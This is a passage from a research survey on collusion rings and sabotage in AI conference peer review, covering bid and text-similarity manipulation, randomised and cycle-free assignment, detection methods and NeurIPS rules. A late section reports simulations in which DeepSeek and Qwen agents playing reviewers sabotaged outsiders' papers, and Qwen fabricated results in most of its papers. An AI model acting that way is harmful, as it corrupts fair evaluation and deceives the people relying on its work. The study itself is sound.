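Outside researchers rarely get the data they need. *A Dataset on Malicious Paper Bidding in Peer Review* (2022) explains that conferences often can't release real bids for privacy reasons. Software that searches bids for collusion rings isn't reliable enough to make up for the missing data, a problem that *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings from Paper Bidding* examines. Even a fairly accurate detector would struggle to measure a rare offence. If it wrongly flagged 1% of honest reviewers, it would flag 200 people at a conference with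 20,000 reviewers and no collusion.

Organisers know more than they publish, but their knowledge is incomplete. They mostly learn about collusion from complaints and from colluders who make mistakes, such as advertising in public. The rise in reports in 2025 and 2026 could mean that collusion is spreading, or that more people are looking for it. In 2021, Littman's impression was that most participants were honest, and nothing published since contradicts him.

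Simulations can't show how many reviewers collude, because the researchers choose that number themselves. Xing and Brian tried 1% to 10% of reviewers. Zhou and colleagues had 20% or 50% of the reviewers who were also authors collude. In *When Reviews Gate Access*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated both collusion and sabotage, and found that collusion changed which papers got in, while sabotage mainly made scores less informative.

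## How is the assignment of reviewers manipulated, and how well do the defences work?

Colluders can help each other only if the conference's software assigns them each other's papers. In simulations they often managed this, either by bidding dishonestly or by making a reviewer's past work look closer to a friend's submission than it was. Conferences can limit the chance that this works, though reviewers then fit their papers somewhat less well. Finding the colluders is much harder, especially when the group is small.

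### Assignment as an optimisation problem

The software first gives every reviewer-paper pair a similarity score, which usually combines text similarity with the reviewer's bid. It then searches for the set of pairs with the highest total score. Each paper must get a fixed number of reviewers, no reviewer may get more than a set number of papers, and nobody may review a paper with which they have a conflict of interest.

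In symbols, let S_rp be the score of reviewer r for paper p, and let x_rp be 1 if r reviews p and 0 otherwise. The software chooses the values of x_rp that

maximise Σ S_rp x_rp, with Σ_r x_rp = ℓ for every paper and Σ_p x_rp ≤ k for every reviewer.

Computer science conferences commonly get about three reviews per paper (ℓ = 3) and assign each reviewer at most six papers (k = 6), though the largest AI conferences now ask for more reviews.

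*A Dataset on Malicious Paper Bidding in Peer Review* scores each reviewer for each paper as (1 + subject match) × 2^bid, a formula modelled on the one NeurIPS used in 2016. The subject match is 0, 0.5 or 1, and the bid is −1 (unwilling), 0 (neutral) or 1 (eager), so an eager bid doubles the score a neutral bid would give. The table shows how much one bid can matter in a small example where three reviewers each take one paper and all bids are neutral except for one possible dishonest bid.

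| | Paper A | Paper B | Paper C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 2 | 1.5 (3 with the dishonest bid) | 1 |
| Reviewer 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Reviewer 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With neutral bids, the best assignment gives A to Reviewer 1, B to Reviewer 2 and C to Reviewer 3, for a total of 6. But Reviewer 1 is a friend of B's author and bids "eager" on B. Swapping the first two reviewers now gives a total of 6.5, so the software swaps them. By the original scores, the new assignment is worth only 5, and the person best qualified to judge B now reviews a different paper.

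The same bid from Reviewer 3, who knows little about B's subject, would have failed. It would have raised their score for B to 2, and the best total with Reviewer 3 on B would have been 5.

Bids strongly influence assignments at real conferences too. At AAAI 2021, 77.4% of assignments went to reviewers who had bid positively on the paper. The organisers estimated that 79.3% of those matches, or about 61% of all assignments, might not have happened without the bid.

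### How far can a dishonest bid reach?

In *Making Paper Reviewing Robust to Bid Manipulation Attacks*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) tested bid manipulation on a synthetic conference, because real bids are confidential. They took 2,446 published AI papers, used 2,483 of their authors as reviewers, generated bids to match the statistics of a large conference, and scored each paper-reviewer pair with NeurIPS's 2014 formula. For each of 400 target papers, they ranked the reviewers by how well they suited the paper and let one reviewer bid dishonestly.

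Reviewers ranked between 16th and 31st had no chance of getting the paper if they bid honestly, but a chance of over 70% if they bid dishonestly. Even reviewers ranked below about 2,000th succeeded 40% of the time. This is worrying because an author looking for an accomplice has far more non-experts than experts to choose from.

In *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) ran a similar test with text similarities from ICLR 2018 and simulated bids. The reviewer ranked eighth for a paper was never assigned it without bidding, but always got it by bidding dishonestly. Dishonest bidding worked just over a quarter of the time for the reviewer ranked 100th. The success rate was probably lower because the scoring formula relied less on bids than Wu and colleagues' formula, under which 99% of assignments went to reviewers who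 had bid positively.

Wu and colleagues' remedy was software that predicts from everyone's bids which kinds of papers each reviewer tends to want, and scores each reviewer-paper pair with these predictions instead of the bids themselves. A lone dishonest bid then made the reviewer less likely to get the paper. A group that knew exactly how the system worked could still sometimes beat it. With ten colluders, a reviewer ranked 51st got the target paper 22% of the time.

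They therefore added a filter that removes a reviewer from a paper's candidates if the reviewer's high rank depends on the bids of a few people. It caught nearly every colluding group no larger than the size it was set for. But when set for groups of five, it also removed 14% of the honest reviewers among the five best candidates for a paper and 66% of those among the best fifty, which left 24 papers short of reviewers. These errors are fairly harmless to honest reviewers, who each lose one possible paper and aren't accused of anything.

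The larger drawback is that reviewers get fewer of the papers they asked for. The share of assignments with a positive bid fell from 99% to about 43%, and the predictions, rather than the filter, caused nearly all of that drop. However, the average text similarity between reviewers and their assigned papers rose from 0.73 to 0.86.

### Can colluders also manipulate text similarity?

ACL Rolling Review and the computer vision conference CVPR have both removed bidding and rely more on text similarity. Wu and colleagues' defence likewise assumes that nobody can tamper with inputs other than bids.

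In *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions*, Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah (2024) found that this assumption is wrong. They studied SPECTER, a publicly available model that NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR have used. SPECTER turns a paper's title and abstract into a vector of 768 numbers, and the similarity of two papers depends on how closely their vectors point in the same direction. The researchers simulated collusion between a reviewer and an author by changing which past papers appeared on the reviewer's profile and rewording the abstract of the author's submission.

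The researchers used 3,218 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2023 and the public profiles of 7,900 of its reviewers. They measured how often the colluding reviewer became one of the five reviewers most similar to the paper, since a paper usually gets three to six reviewers. In most tests the colluding reviewer started in 101st place, because OpenReview sets the similarity of anyone below 100th place to zero.

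| Test | Reviewer's original rank | Share reaching the top five |
|---|---|---|
| People checked every change to the abstract (25 pairs) | 101st | 92% |
| An LLM changed the abstract unsupervised (300 pairs) | 101st | 93% |
| The reviewer edited the profile and nobody changed the abstract | 101st | 41% |
| An LLM changed the abstract unsupervised (100 pairs) | 1,001st | 67% |

A reviewer ranked 1,001st usually works on something quite different, so the last result means that colluders need not even share a specialism.

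The changes were also hard to spot. In a trial with 116 responses, researchers read either an original or an altered abstract without knowing which. They complained more often about the altered abstracts, but also about many of the originals, so an author accused of tampering could plausibly reply that the abstract was just badly written.

Reaching the top five does not guarantee the assignment, because the software also has to balance workloads and several other reviewers may have nearly the same score. The tests covered only accepted papers, and the pool left out reviewers whose profiles the researchers couldn't identify. The success rates therefore measure how easily colluders can distort one important input, not how often they would get the paper at a real conference.

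Two simple changes help. *Vulnerability of Automated Text Matching–Based Reviewer Assignments to Collusions*, a shorter account of the work, reports that the success rate fell to 19% when reviewers had to list ten past papers. It was also lower when the software averaged the similarity over a reviewer's past papers (32%) than when it used only the closest one (49%). But conferences generally prefer the closest match because it seems to measure expertise better. An average would make a specialist in two fields look mediocre in both.

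Hsieh and colleagues told the reviewing platform what they had found. It has since built safeguards, which one major AI conference has already used.

### Capping the chance of any match

Conferences would lose useful information if they dropped every input that people can manipulate. Bids, for example, help reviewers get papers that suit them (Jecmen, Shah and colleagues, 2022, *Tradeoffs in Preventing Manipulation in Paper Bidding for Reviewer Assignment*). The 2020 paper on randomised assignment keeps the bids but makes the outcome uncertain. Program chairs set a maximum probability for each pairing of reviewer and paper, for example 50%, and no bid can raise the chance of that assignment above the maximum.

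Let F_rp be the probability that reviewer r gets paper p, and Q_rp the maximum that the chairs allow. The software solves a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers handle quickly:

maximise Σ S_rp F_rp, with 0 ≤ F_rp ≤ Q_rp for every pair, Σ_r F_rp = ℓ for every paper and Σ_p F_rp ≤ k for every reviewer.

The conference still has to turn these probabilities into an actual assignment. Drawing each pair at random independently would leave some papers with five reviewers and others with none, so the software adjusts linked pairs together. It looks for a closed loop of undecided pairs, such as Reviewer 1 with Paper A, Paper A with Reviewer 2, Reviewer 2 with Paper B, and Paper B with Reviewer 1. Going round the loop, it alternately raises and lowers the probabilities by the same amount, so each paper keeps its expected number of reviewers. It stops when one of the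 probabilities reaches 0 or 1, which settles that pair, and then looks for another loop.

The software can make these changes in two directions, raising the probability of either the first pair in the loop or the second. If the first direction allows a shift of α and the other a shift of β, the software picks the first with probability β/(α + β). The expected change is then zero, so every pair keeps exactly the probability F_rp that the linear program gave it. If all four pairs in the loop start at 50%, a single coin toss decides all four assignments.

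Jecmen and colleagues found that a 50% cap kept 90.8% of the best possible total similarity on the ICLR 2018 data, which had 911 papers and 2,435 reviewers. The calculation took 41 seconds. In the three-by-three example, the same cap would cut the expected total from 6 to 4.75, or 79% of its uncapped value, because each paper has only one well-matched reviewer. A large conference usually has several good candidates for each paper, so sharing the chances among them reduces total similarity less.

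The cap's main advantage is that it applies however somebody cheats, whether they falsify their bids, their profile or the abstract, and whether they want to help a friend or hurt a rival. It also doesn't require anyone to decide who is dishonest.

A 50% chance is still high. Someone who tries the same thing at three conferences would have up to an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once, and an author with several allies has several chances at each. A lower cap would protect better but reduce similarity further. The cap also doesn't affect what colluders write once they have the paper. Because it spreads assignments over more people, it sometimes gave very poorly matched reviewers a slightly better chance of success than the standard method did.

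Whether a cap is worthwhile depends partly on how much harm collusion does. Xing and Brian simulated pacts between strangers involving 5% of reviewers. The pacts pushed up to 70 honest papers off the accepted list, but the average quality of accepted papers fell by only 0.002 standard deviations because the replacements were nearly as good. The harm fell mainly on the displaced authors, whereas a cap makes the match slightly worse for a great many papers. Nobody has measured how much a 9% loss of similarity lowers the quality of the reviews, so the comparison remains a matter of judgement.

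Chairs can also set different caps for different pairs, such as a low one for a reviewer and author who used to work together. Another version stops two reviewers from the same institution from getting the same paper. When reviewers were placed in random groups of 15, this rule did not measurably reduce the similarity between reviewers and their assigned papers. AAAI used randomised assignment for part of its 2022 conference.

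### Breaking up reciprocal reviews

Conferences can stop two authors from reviewing each other's papers, a pattern called a two-cycle, as AAAI did in 2021. They can also forbid longer cycles, such as one in which the first author reviews the second's paper, the second reviews the third's and the third reviews the first's.

Boehmer, Bredereck and Nichterlein concluded in 2022, according to a summary by Li and colleagues, that assignments without short cycles are hard to compute in general but that software can find them in practice. They are hard to compute because a ban on cycles links decisions that the standard method can treat separately. For example, whether Reviewer 1 may take Paper B depends on who reviews Reviewer 1's own paper.

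Banning two-cycles has few drawbacks and stops the simplest deals, but people can adapt. *A Dataset on Malicious Paper Bidding in Peer Review* describes a mock conference in which 31 participants, mostly doctoral students, tried to get assigned to their partners' papers. Four of them arranged their bids in a cycle, though the organisers hadn't suggested it. A ban on two-cycles doesn't cover cycles of three or four people. Colluders can also repay a favour at a different conference, so that neither conference's organisers see a cycle.

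### Keeping reviewers away from their competitors

Sabotage needs a different defence, because a saboteur can act alone. *On Strategyproof Conference Peer Review*, by Xu and colleagues, proposes dividing authors and their papers into groups so that no reviewer can affect the outcome of their own paper.

With two groups, each group's authors review only the other group's papers, and the conference fills a fixed number of places in each group separately. If a reviewer in the first group unfairly marks down a paper, the place goes to another paper in the second group. The reviewer gains nothing, because their own paper competes only within the first group.

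The guarantee is strong, but it holds only if no author has papers in both groups, so a paper's co-authors must all be in the same group. At a conference with tens of thousands of authors, chains of shared papers probably connect a large share of them. Organisers could break the chains by excusing well-connected authors from reviewing, but these are often the experienced people they need most. Each paper would also lose the potential reviewers in its own group, which matters most in small fields.

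The split does little to prevent collusion. Two friends in opposite groups can still review each other's papers, and a random split would put about half of all pairs in opposite groups. Rabinovitz, Gonen and colleagues (2026) point out more generally in *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* that such methods remove the incentives of individuals but not of groups acting together. This is a serious limitation because there is more evidence of collusion than of sabotage at AI conferences.

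### Do the defences work with 20,000 papers?

A method that takes seconds for 900 papers may be impractical for 20,000, because the number of possible paper-reviewer pairs grows with the square of the conference's size. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment*, compared five methods on a synthetic conference with 20,000 papers and 22,000 reviewers. Their own method, RAMP, combines random assignment with penalties for undesirable patterns.

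| Method | Running time | Similarity kept | Two-cycles | Pairs of past co-authors reviewing the same paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard assignment | 10 minutes | 100% | 86 | 163 |
| Randomised, with a cap on each pair | 10 minutes | 99.9% | 86 | 172 |
| Randomised, with a reward for spreading the chances | 29 minutes | 98.0% | 117 | 150 |
| Explicit rules, as at AAAI 2021 | 4.8 hours | 98.5% | 0 | 0 |
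| RAMP | 18 minutes | 97.4% | 1 | 21 |

Randomness alone did not reduce two-cycles, and one random method produced more of them than the standard assignment. The explicit rules removed every two-cycle but took nearly five hours. RAMP took about a sixteenth of that time and removed all but one.

All five methods considered only the 1,000 best reviewers for each paper and the 1,000 best papers for each reviewer, because the full problem needed too much memory. RAMP's formula contains curved functions, which are slow to optimise, so the software approximates them with short straight lines. Without this step, the calculation took 4.6 hours. RAMP also penalises two-cycles instead of forbidding them, so the software can keep one if avoiding it would make the match much worse. For two people who have bid on each other's papers, the penalty grows with the chance that each is assigned the other's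 paper.

These results show that the defence is fast enough, but not that it would stop determined colluders. The synthetic reviewers bid at random within their fields, so the 86 two-cycles were coincidences. Cui and colleagues also set the cap at 90% for all three random methods, which explains why similarity barely fell. With that cap, a colluder who manipulates the inputs successfully could still receive the target paper nine times out of ten. A 50% cap protects much better, but how much it would reduce similarity at this scale is still unknown.

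According to Cui and colleagues, NeurIPS assigned reviewers in 2024 and 2025 using the formula that rewards spreading the chances of assignment across reviewers.

### Can software find the colluders?

Capping and cycle-breaking leave colluders in the reviewer pool, where they can try again. Conferences could use detection to remove them, but only if it rarely flags honest people.

*On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings from Paper Bidding* tested whether colluders can be detected from their bids. The researchers used real bids from AAMAS 2021, a conference on autonomous agents, covering 526 papers and 596 reviewers. They also used Wu and colleagues' synthetic conference. In each dataset, they drew an arrow from one reviewer to another if the first had bid on a paper by the second. A collusion ring should then appear as a group with unusually many arrows among its members.

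Honest groups looked much like colluding ones. In the AAMAS data, there were 13 groups of six authors who had all bid on one another's work. The synthetic data had six such groups of nine authors. A detector that looks for mutual bids would wrongly flag these groups. The AAMAS count is approximate because the researchers had to guess who wrote each paper from the declared conflicts of interest.

The researchers then planted rings by picking authors at random and adding bids between them, and ran several algorithms designed to find groups densely linked by bids. They scored each result by dividing the number of people in both the detected group and the true ring by the number in either. When ten colluders bid on all of one another's papers, no algorithm averaged more than 31%. An algorithm that named ten people, five of them colluders, would score 33%, and a conference acting on such a list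 would punish about as many innocent reviewers as colluders.

Larger rings were easier to find. The group flagged by one algorithm, which had previously caught fake followers on Twitter, had an overlap of 3% with a 12-member ring in the AAMAS data, but 85% with 14 members and 100% with 18. These results held only when everyone in the ring bid on everyone else's papers. When members made half of those bids, the algorithm missed even rings of 34.

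In one dataset, colluders who escaped detection still got to review up to 30% of one another's papers, and up to 54% of them had at least one paper reviewed by another member of their ring. In the other dataset, the figures were up to 24% and up to 35%.

Real rings may be harder to find than the planted ones, because colluders probably work in the same field, where honest researchers often bid on each other's papers too. But the algorithms used only bids and authorship, while organisers can also check whether a reviewer has any expertise in the paper's subject, which would expose some of the cruder attempts.

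### What if organisers look at the scores instead?

Rabinovitz and colleagues look for collusion after the reviews are in. Their method removes all reviews by a suspected group and recalculates which papers the conference would accept. If w is the number of places, the group's score is

δ = 100 × (group's accepted papers with its reviews − group's accepted papers without them) / w.

Two other scores measure how much the group lowered outsiders' ratings and how widely reviewers disagreed about the group's own papers. The software calculates the same scores for 200 random groups of the same size. It flags the suspected group if at most one of the random groups scores as high, which means that fewer than 1% of groups would be expected to do so by chance.

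The researchers tested this with 2,594 submissions and their ratings from ICLR 2021. ICLR doesn't reveal who wrote which review, so they invented the reviewers, assigned them at random and simulated the collusion. Using all three scores, they detected most kinds of ring almost every time once the ring had about 20 members. With the first score alone, the ring had to have about 50 members. False alarms stayed below 1% for each test.

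Organisers don't know whom to suspect, so Rabinovitz and colleagues divide the reviewers into clusters with similar interests and employers, 79 of them in the ICLR data. Even if all 79 were innocent, tests with a 1% error rate would flag about one on average, or more if three scores were used. The researchers say they also control the error rate across the whole search.

A deeper problem is that the comparison groups are random. Honest specialists often review and admire one another's work, so removing their reviews could also lead to fewer of their papers being accepted. The simulation assigned honest reviewers at random, so it contained no such communities and couldn't be used to measure how often the method would flag them.

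In both studies, detection therefore works best on rings of around 15 to 20 people or more, whereas the pacts that AAAI warned about in 2026 involved two people.

### NeurIPS's rules against collusion

Conferences also rely on the threat of punishment. NeurIPS (2026) writes in its main track handbook that a few reviewers have engaged in "deceptive bidding practices" in past years. It forbids authors from secretly cooperating with reviewers, area chairs or senior area chairs to get favourable reviews. It also forbids reviewers and chairs from asking committee colleagues for information about their own submissions.

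The penalties are removal from the reviewing system, rejection of all the offender's papers under consideration, and sanctions at future conferences. NeurIPS may also give offenders' names to its sister conferences and inform their employers. It can act at any point in the review process.

False declarations of conflicts of interest can steer the assignment as effectively as false bids, so separate rules cover them. Omitting a conflict lets a friend review the paper, and inventing one keeps a critical reviewer away. Everyone must declare their employers and research article co-authors from the last three years, their doctoral supervisors and students, and their close personal relationships. Authors who try to influence the assignment with false declarations risk having their papers rejected without review.

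People can disclose a sensitive conflict of interest only to the program chairs. If the chairs doubt it is genuine, they may ask the conference's ethics and grievances committee to investigate confidentially.

NeurIPS notifies people accused of collusion and lets them respond, but the chairs have little time, so their decision is final. The anti-collusion rules don't specify how much evidence the chairs need. A suspicious pattern of bids can justify blocking an assignment or starting an investigation, but because the detectors are so unreliable, it is weak grounds for rejecting someone's papers and writing to their employer.

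## Does a larger conference make collusion easier or harder?

Growth makes collusion harder if the conference draws each paper's reviewers at random from one large pool, because an author's allies become a smaller share of the people who might review the paper. If reviewers bid for papers and the share of bids that succeed stays steady as the conference grows, growth gives almost no protection. Li and colleagues proved both results and tested them in 6,660 simulated conferences with up to 10,000 participants.

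The simulation matches public statistics from NeurIPS and ICLR. Every participant is both an author and a reviewer in one research area. Four reviewers score each paper on ICLR's scale, with random errors, and the conference accepts the top 27% in each area. When nobody cheats, a second committee would change 27% of decisions, close to the 23% in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. Colluders give an ally's paper the top score. Saboteurs score a competitor's paper two steps too low, for example 3 instead of 6.

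### Random assignment

Suppose an author has m allies among the A − 1 other people in the pool, and the conference draws R of them at random to review the author's paper. The first reviewer drawn is not an ally with probability 1 − m/(A − 1). If so, the next draw comes from a pool with one honest reviewer fewer, so the chance of avoiding the allies falls slightly each time. The probability that the paper meets at least one ally is

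P = 1 − (1 − m/(A − 1)) × (1 − m/(A − 2)) × … × (1 − m/(A − R)).

Let E = Rm/(A − 1), the average number of allies among the paper's reviewers. None of the R factors exceeds 1 − m/(A − 1), which is at most e^(−m/(A − 1)), so their product is at most e^(−E). The chance of meeting at least one ally also can't exceed the average number of allies. Therefore

1 − e^(−E) ≤ P ≤ E.

In a collusion ring of 20, each author has 19 allies. If a conference randomly assigns four of its 10,000 reviewers to each paper, the expected number of allies reviewing a ring member's paper is 4 × 19/9,999 = 0.0076, so about one such paper in 130 gets an ally as a reviewer. With only 100 reviewers, the chance of getting at least one ally is 58%.

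In the simulation, one ally's top score changed the decision for about 31% of papers, those near the cutoff. Multiplying the 0.0076 chance of meeting an ally by 0.31 gives 0.24%, which closely matches the 0.243% of papers that the simulated ring of 20 got accepted through collusion.

### What bidding changes

Now suppose each ally bids on the paper, and each bid succeeds independently with probability p before the software fills the remaining places at random. All m bids fail with probability (1 − p)^m, so

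P ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^m.

This formula doesn't depend on the size of the reviewer pool. With 19 allies and p = 10%, an ally is assigned to the paper at least 86.5% of the time, whether the conference has 1,000 reviewers or 100,000. The table shows results for a pool of 10,000.

| How the conference assigns reviewers | Ring of 5: papers that meet an ally | Ring of 5: papers accepted through collusion | Ring of 20: papers that meet an ally | Ring of 20: papers accepted through collusion |
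|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.16% | 0.055% | 0.77% | 0.243% |
| 10% of allies' bids succeed | 34.5% | 11.2% | 86.8% | 42.7% |
| 30% of allies' bids succeed | At least 76% | 29.2% | At least 99.9% | 71.0% |

The ring of 20 does so well with bidding because several allies often review the same paper. If each bid has a 30% chance of succeeding (p = 30%), there is an 87% chance that at least four of the 19 succeed, which is enough to fill every reviewer place on the paper. About 27% of the ring's papers would probably have been accepted without collusion, so almost all of the ring's papers get in when it colludes.

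Reviewer shortages make collusion easier. When the researchers cut the number of reviewers per paper from four to two in a pool of 1,000, the success rate of a ring of five rose from 30% to 46%, because one top score then counted for half the average.

### How rarely would bids have to succeed?

To keep the chance that a ring member's paper goes to at least one of m allies at or below x, the conference must limit each ally's chance of a successful bid, p, to at most 1 − (1 − x)^(1/m). For x = 10%, the limit is 0.55% against a ring of 20 (m = 19) and 2.60% against a ring of five (m = 4).

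Li and colleagues suggest enforcing this with randomised assignment, which caps the probability of each pairing. But the organisers don't know who the allies are, so they would have to cap every pair. With each pair capped at 0.55%, a paper would need more than 700 possible reviewers to fill four places, and many specialisms don't have that many competent people. The 2.60% cap would still require more than 150. Caps used in practice have been far looser. AAAI used 52% in 2022 when it assigned one senior reviewer to each of 8,450 papers, according to *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023).

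No conference seems to have published how often dishonest bids succeed. In Xing and Brian's simulations, a reviewer who placed a simple dishonest bid was assigned the paper 31% of the time, compared with 0.3% for the same reviewer without a bid. *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of the 16,010 reviewers with at least one positive bid received only papers they had bid on. Most bids could still have failed, because someone who bids on 40 papers and receives four of them has a success rate of 10%. Even that rate is about 18 times the limit for a ring of 20.

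Growth alone probably won't lower p, the chance that a dishonest bid succeeds. If papers and reviewers grow at the same rate, and each reviewer bids on as many papers as before, each paper attracts the same number of competing bids. If papers grow faster than reviewers, as at several recent conferences, each paper attracts fewer bids, and a dishonest bid may succeed more often.

The assumption that bids succeed independently matters more for the exact numbers. Suppose all 19 bids succeed or fail together, perhaps because the software scores the whole ring as a poor match for the paper. The chance of meeting an ally is then p, or 10% instead of 86.5%. If at most one ally can get the paper, the chance is higher than in the formula. In both cases, a larger pool helps only if it lowers p.

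### Does the pool grow with the conference?

In these formulas, A is the number of people who might review a particular paper, which can stay small even at a huge conference. When Li and colleagues increased the number of participants from 500 to 5,000 but kept 100 people in each area, the effect of cheating on the total quality of accepted papers changed by at most 0.8 percentage points. Growth makes collusion harder only if the research areas also get larger, or if the software draws reviewers from a wider pool.

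Real reviewers often work in several areas, which enlarges the pool, but software that looks for the closest experts shrinks it again. For example, Zhou and colleagues simulated a conference, CABAL, in which a language model played 140 reviewers based on real researchers' profiles and judged 100 invented papers. The colluders formed rings of two or three people with similar expertise.

Even when these people bid honestly, at least one partner was assigned to review 28% to 30% of the papers the ring would have targeted. Drawing three reviewers at random from the other 139 would have given only 2% to 4%, so the matching had in effect reduced the pool to perhaps 10 or 20 people. When the ring bid dishonestly, the share rose to 72% to 77%.

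Li and colleagues also let participants choose their allies in every round, with random assignment within each area. The table shows the results when each participant could have up to 150 allies. The last column gives the total quality of accepted papers relative to an honest conference.

| Reviewers in the area | Change in total quality |
|---|---|
| 100 | −35.0% |
| 250 | −18.3% |
| 500 | −6.5% |
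| 1,000 | −2.7% |

In the three larger areas, participants had about 100 allies each, so the improvement came from allies making up a smaller share of the area. In the area of 100 people, they allied with about half of their colleagues. A curve based on E, fitted to areas of up to 250 people, also predicted how much of the accepted list would change in the larger ones.

### Why can the whole conference look healthy?

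The papers that collusion lets in can be nearly as good as those it keeps out, as in Xing and Brian's simulation. In an area of 1,000 people with about 31 allies each, collusion kept out 12% of the papers that honest scores would have accepted, but total quality fell by only 0.3%.

CABAL's effects on the conference as a whole were also modest. On a 10-point scale, colluders scored their partners' papers about two points higher than honest reviewers of the same papers did. When half of the reviewers who were also authors colluded, the average score of all papers rose from 4.34 to 4.72. The 30 highest-scoring papers included about 23 of the 30 that an independent grader had ranked best, the same as without collusion.

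That comparison could miss a lot, because colluders might replace the other seven papers without changing the overlap. The language model that played the reviewers was also the grader, and it judged each paper only by its title and abstract. Zhou and colleagues warn that their results don't estimate what happens at real conferences.

Collusion doesn't help everyone who takes part. When Li and colleagues put rings of 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20 people in the same area, members of the rings of 2, 3 and 5 had fewer papers accepted than if nobody had colluded, because papers from the larger rings displaced theirs.

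### Why does sabotage do a different kind of damage?

In the simulations by Li and colleagues, every 1% of reviews that were collusive changed 4.4% of the accepted list, compared with 0.7% for every 1% that were sabotage. If a paper has four reviews, an ally who gives it a 10 instead of a 5 raises its average by 1.25 points. A saboteur who gives it a 3 instead of a 6 lowers the average by only 0.75, and many of the papers targeted would have been rejected anyway.

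Sabotage lowered the correlation between papers' average scores and their true quality by 0.20, while collusion lowered it by just 0.002. Sabotage had the larger effect because it spreads errors over many papers, whereas collusion distorts the scores of a few.

However, this second comparison isn't adjusted for the number of dishonest reviews. Rings of five made up a fifth of each area of 100, so random assignment would have sent only about 0.8% of reviews to an ally, while there were far more opportunities for sabotage. The main runs also included random errors in participants' decisions, which led to more sabotage than their interests justified. Under ordinary submission limits, sabotage reduced total quality by about 7% with these errors but only 1.5% without them.

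### Why do rings have more reason to sabotage?

Successful sabotage frees a place for one of N rejected papers. If each is equally likely to get it and q of them belong to the saboteur, the expected gain is q/N acceptances. If the saboteur belongs to a ring of k people with q rejected papers each, and values the other members' acceptances as much as their own, the expected gain rises to kq/N while the risk of punishment stays the same.

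At a conference with 15,000 rejected papers, this raises the expected gain for a ring of 20 with one rejected paper each from 1 in 15,000 to 1 in 750, which is still small. In the simulation's much smaller areas, ring members marked down outsiders 12 to 23 percentage points more often than other reviewers did.

The multiplication by k depends on colluders caring about the whole ring. Colleagues in one laboratory might, but two strangers who have swapped paper titles probably don't. When the researchers told simulated ring members to count only their own acceptances, the members no longer sabotaged more than non-members did.

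Whether collusion is worthwhile also depends on the punishment. The simulated organisers audited a random 1% of dishonest reviews and banned those reviewers from submitting for two rounds. An average participant had about 0.29 papers accepted per round, so a ban meant losing about 0.58 acceptances. With a 1% chance of being caught, the expected loss from a dishonest review was about 0.006 acceptances. A ring gained about 0.31 acceptances by boosting a member's paper, roughly fifty times the expected loss.

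Whether to sabotage was a much closer decision. In an area of 100 people, an average person acting alone gained about 0.01 acceptances from each successful attempt, so sabotage was worth the risk only if it had about a 60% chance of success. A member of a ring of five needed only a 12% chance. Doubling the audit rate would therefore deter most people from sabotaging alone but would barely affect collusion.

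Organisers can't see what score a reviewer honestly had in mind, so real audits work differently. For its 2027 conference, AAAI planned to audit the reviews of pairs of reviewers who still ended up reviewing each other's papers, looking for unusual or poorly supported scores. Targeted checks should catch more colluders than a random 1% audit, but they would miss one-way favours and most sabotage.

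Conferences could also encourage sabotage by accident. When the simulated conference let people with higher past scores submit more papers, giving a rival a low score also reduced how many papers the rival could submit later. Reviewers then took 61% of their opportunities to sabotage, up from 10% under a fixed submission limit.

### What if only previously accepted authors may review?

ICLR 2027 counts only authors with accepted papers at major venues as qualified reviewers. Li and colleagues tested a similar rule, with 70% of participants qualified at the start. That share is fairly realistic. *Governance Outruns Analysis* (Xing and Brian, 2026) reports that about 65% of ICLR 2026 authors would meet ICLR's new standard.

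The rule made little difference when everyone was honest. Those qualified at the start had 0.285 papers accepted per round, and the others had 0.282. When sabotage was possible, the figures were 0.316 and 0.287, because only qualified people could mark down their rivals.

Newcomers were at a similar disadvantage, though a small one, as the simulated conference grew from 500 to 2,000 people. In runs where an acceptance qualified someone to review for 24 rounds, established participants' acceptance rate was 0.5 percentage points higher than newcomers' without cheating, and 3.2 points higher with both collusion and sabotage. Cheating widened the gap less, by 1.4 points, in a separate set of runs where the conference grew faster, to 5,000 people.

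### How did language models behave as reviewers?

The participants so far followed a formula that maximised their expected acceptances. Li and colleagues also ran 90 smaller conferences in which a language model from DeepSeek or Qwen made the participants' decisions. Each conference had 50 participants in one area, including two rings of five. The table shows how often reviewers took an opportunity to sabotage an outsider's paper.

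| Decision-maker | What ring members were told to maximise | Ring members | Other reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | The ring's acceptances | 75% | 12% |
| DeepSeek | Their own acceptances | 39% | 12% |
| Qwen | The ring's acceptances | 30% | 13% |
| Qwen | Their own acceptances | 26% | 15% |
| Formula | Their own acceptances | 14% | 17% |

Both language models sabotaged outsiders more when they belonged to a ring, even if they had no stake in the other members' papers. The researchers see this as a bias towards one's own group, which earlier studies have also found in language models. But the instructions told ring members that they belonged to an "informal alliance", and the models may have been following the role this implied, so different wording might give different results.

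Qwen fabricated results in more than half of its papers, while DeepSeek almost never did, so these runs are better evidence about language models than about human researchers.

In DeepSeek's conferences, sabotage even raised the total quality of accepted papers, by 8% under a fixed submission limit and by 15% when the limit depended on past scores. This is probably because authors submitted more. They chose to submit at least one paper 93% of the time, up from 87%, under the fixed limit, and 84% of the time, up from 72%, under the score-based limit. Because the conference accepts a constant share of submissions, it accepted more papers, which raised the total even if the average paper was no better.

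### Can strangers trust each other to collude?

Li and colleagues assume that ring members keep their promises. Xing and Brian ask why strangers would. Once a reviewer has been assigned a partner's paper, writing an inflated review takes effort and risks punishment, while the fate of the reviewer's own paper depends on what the partner does. If the two will never deal with each other again, each does better by breaking the promise, whatever the other does. Both should expect this, so neither has a reason to bid on the other's paper.

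Repeated dealings can make the pact worthwhile. Let b be the value of receiving an inflated review, c the cost of writing one, including the risk of punishment, and s the cost of using up a bid. If bids succeed with probability p, keeping the pact brings pb − pc − s per round. Someone who cheats gains pb once and then loses the partner. Let δ be how much the next round counts relative to this one, including the chance that the partnership lasts. Keeping the pact pays if

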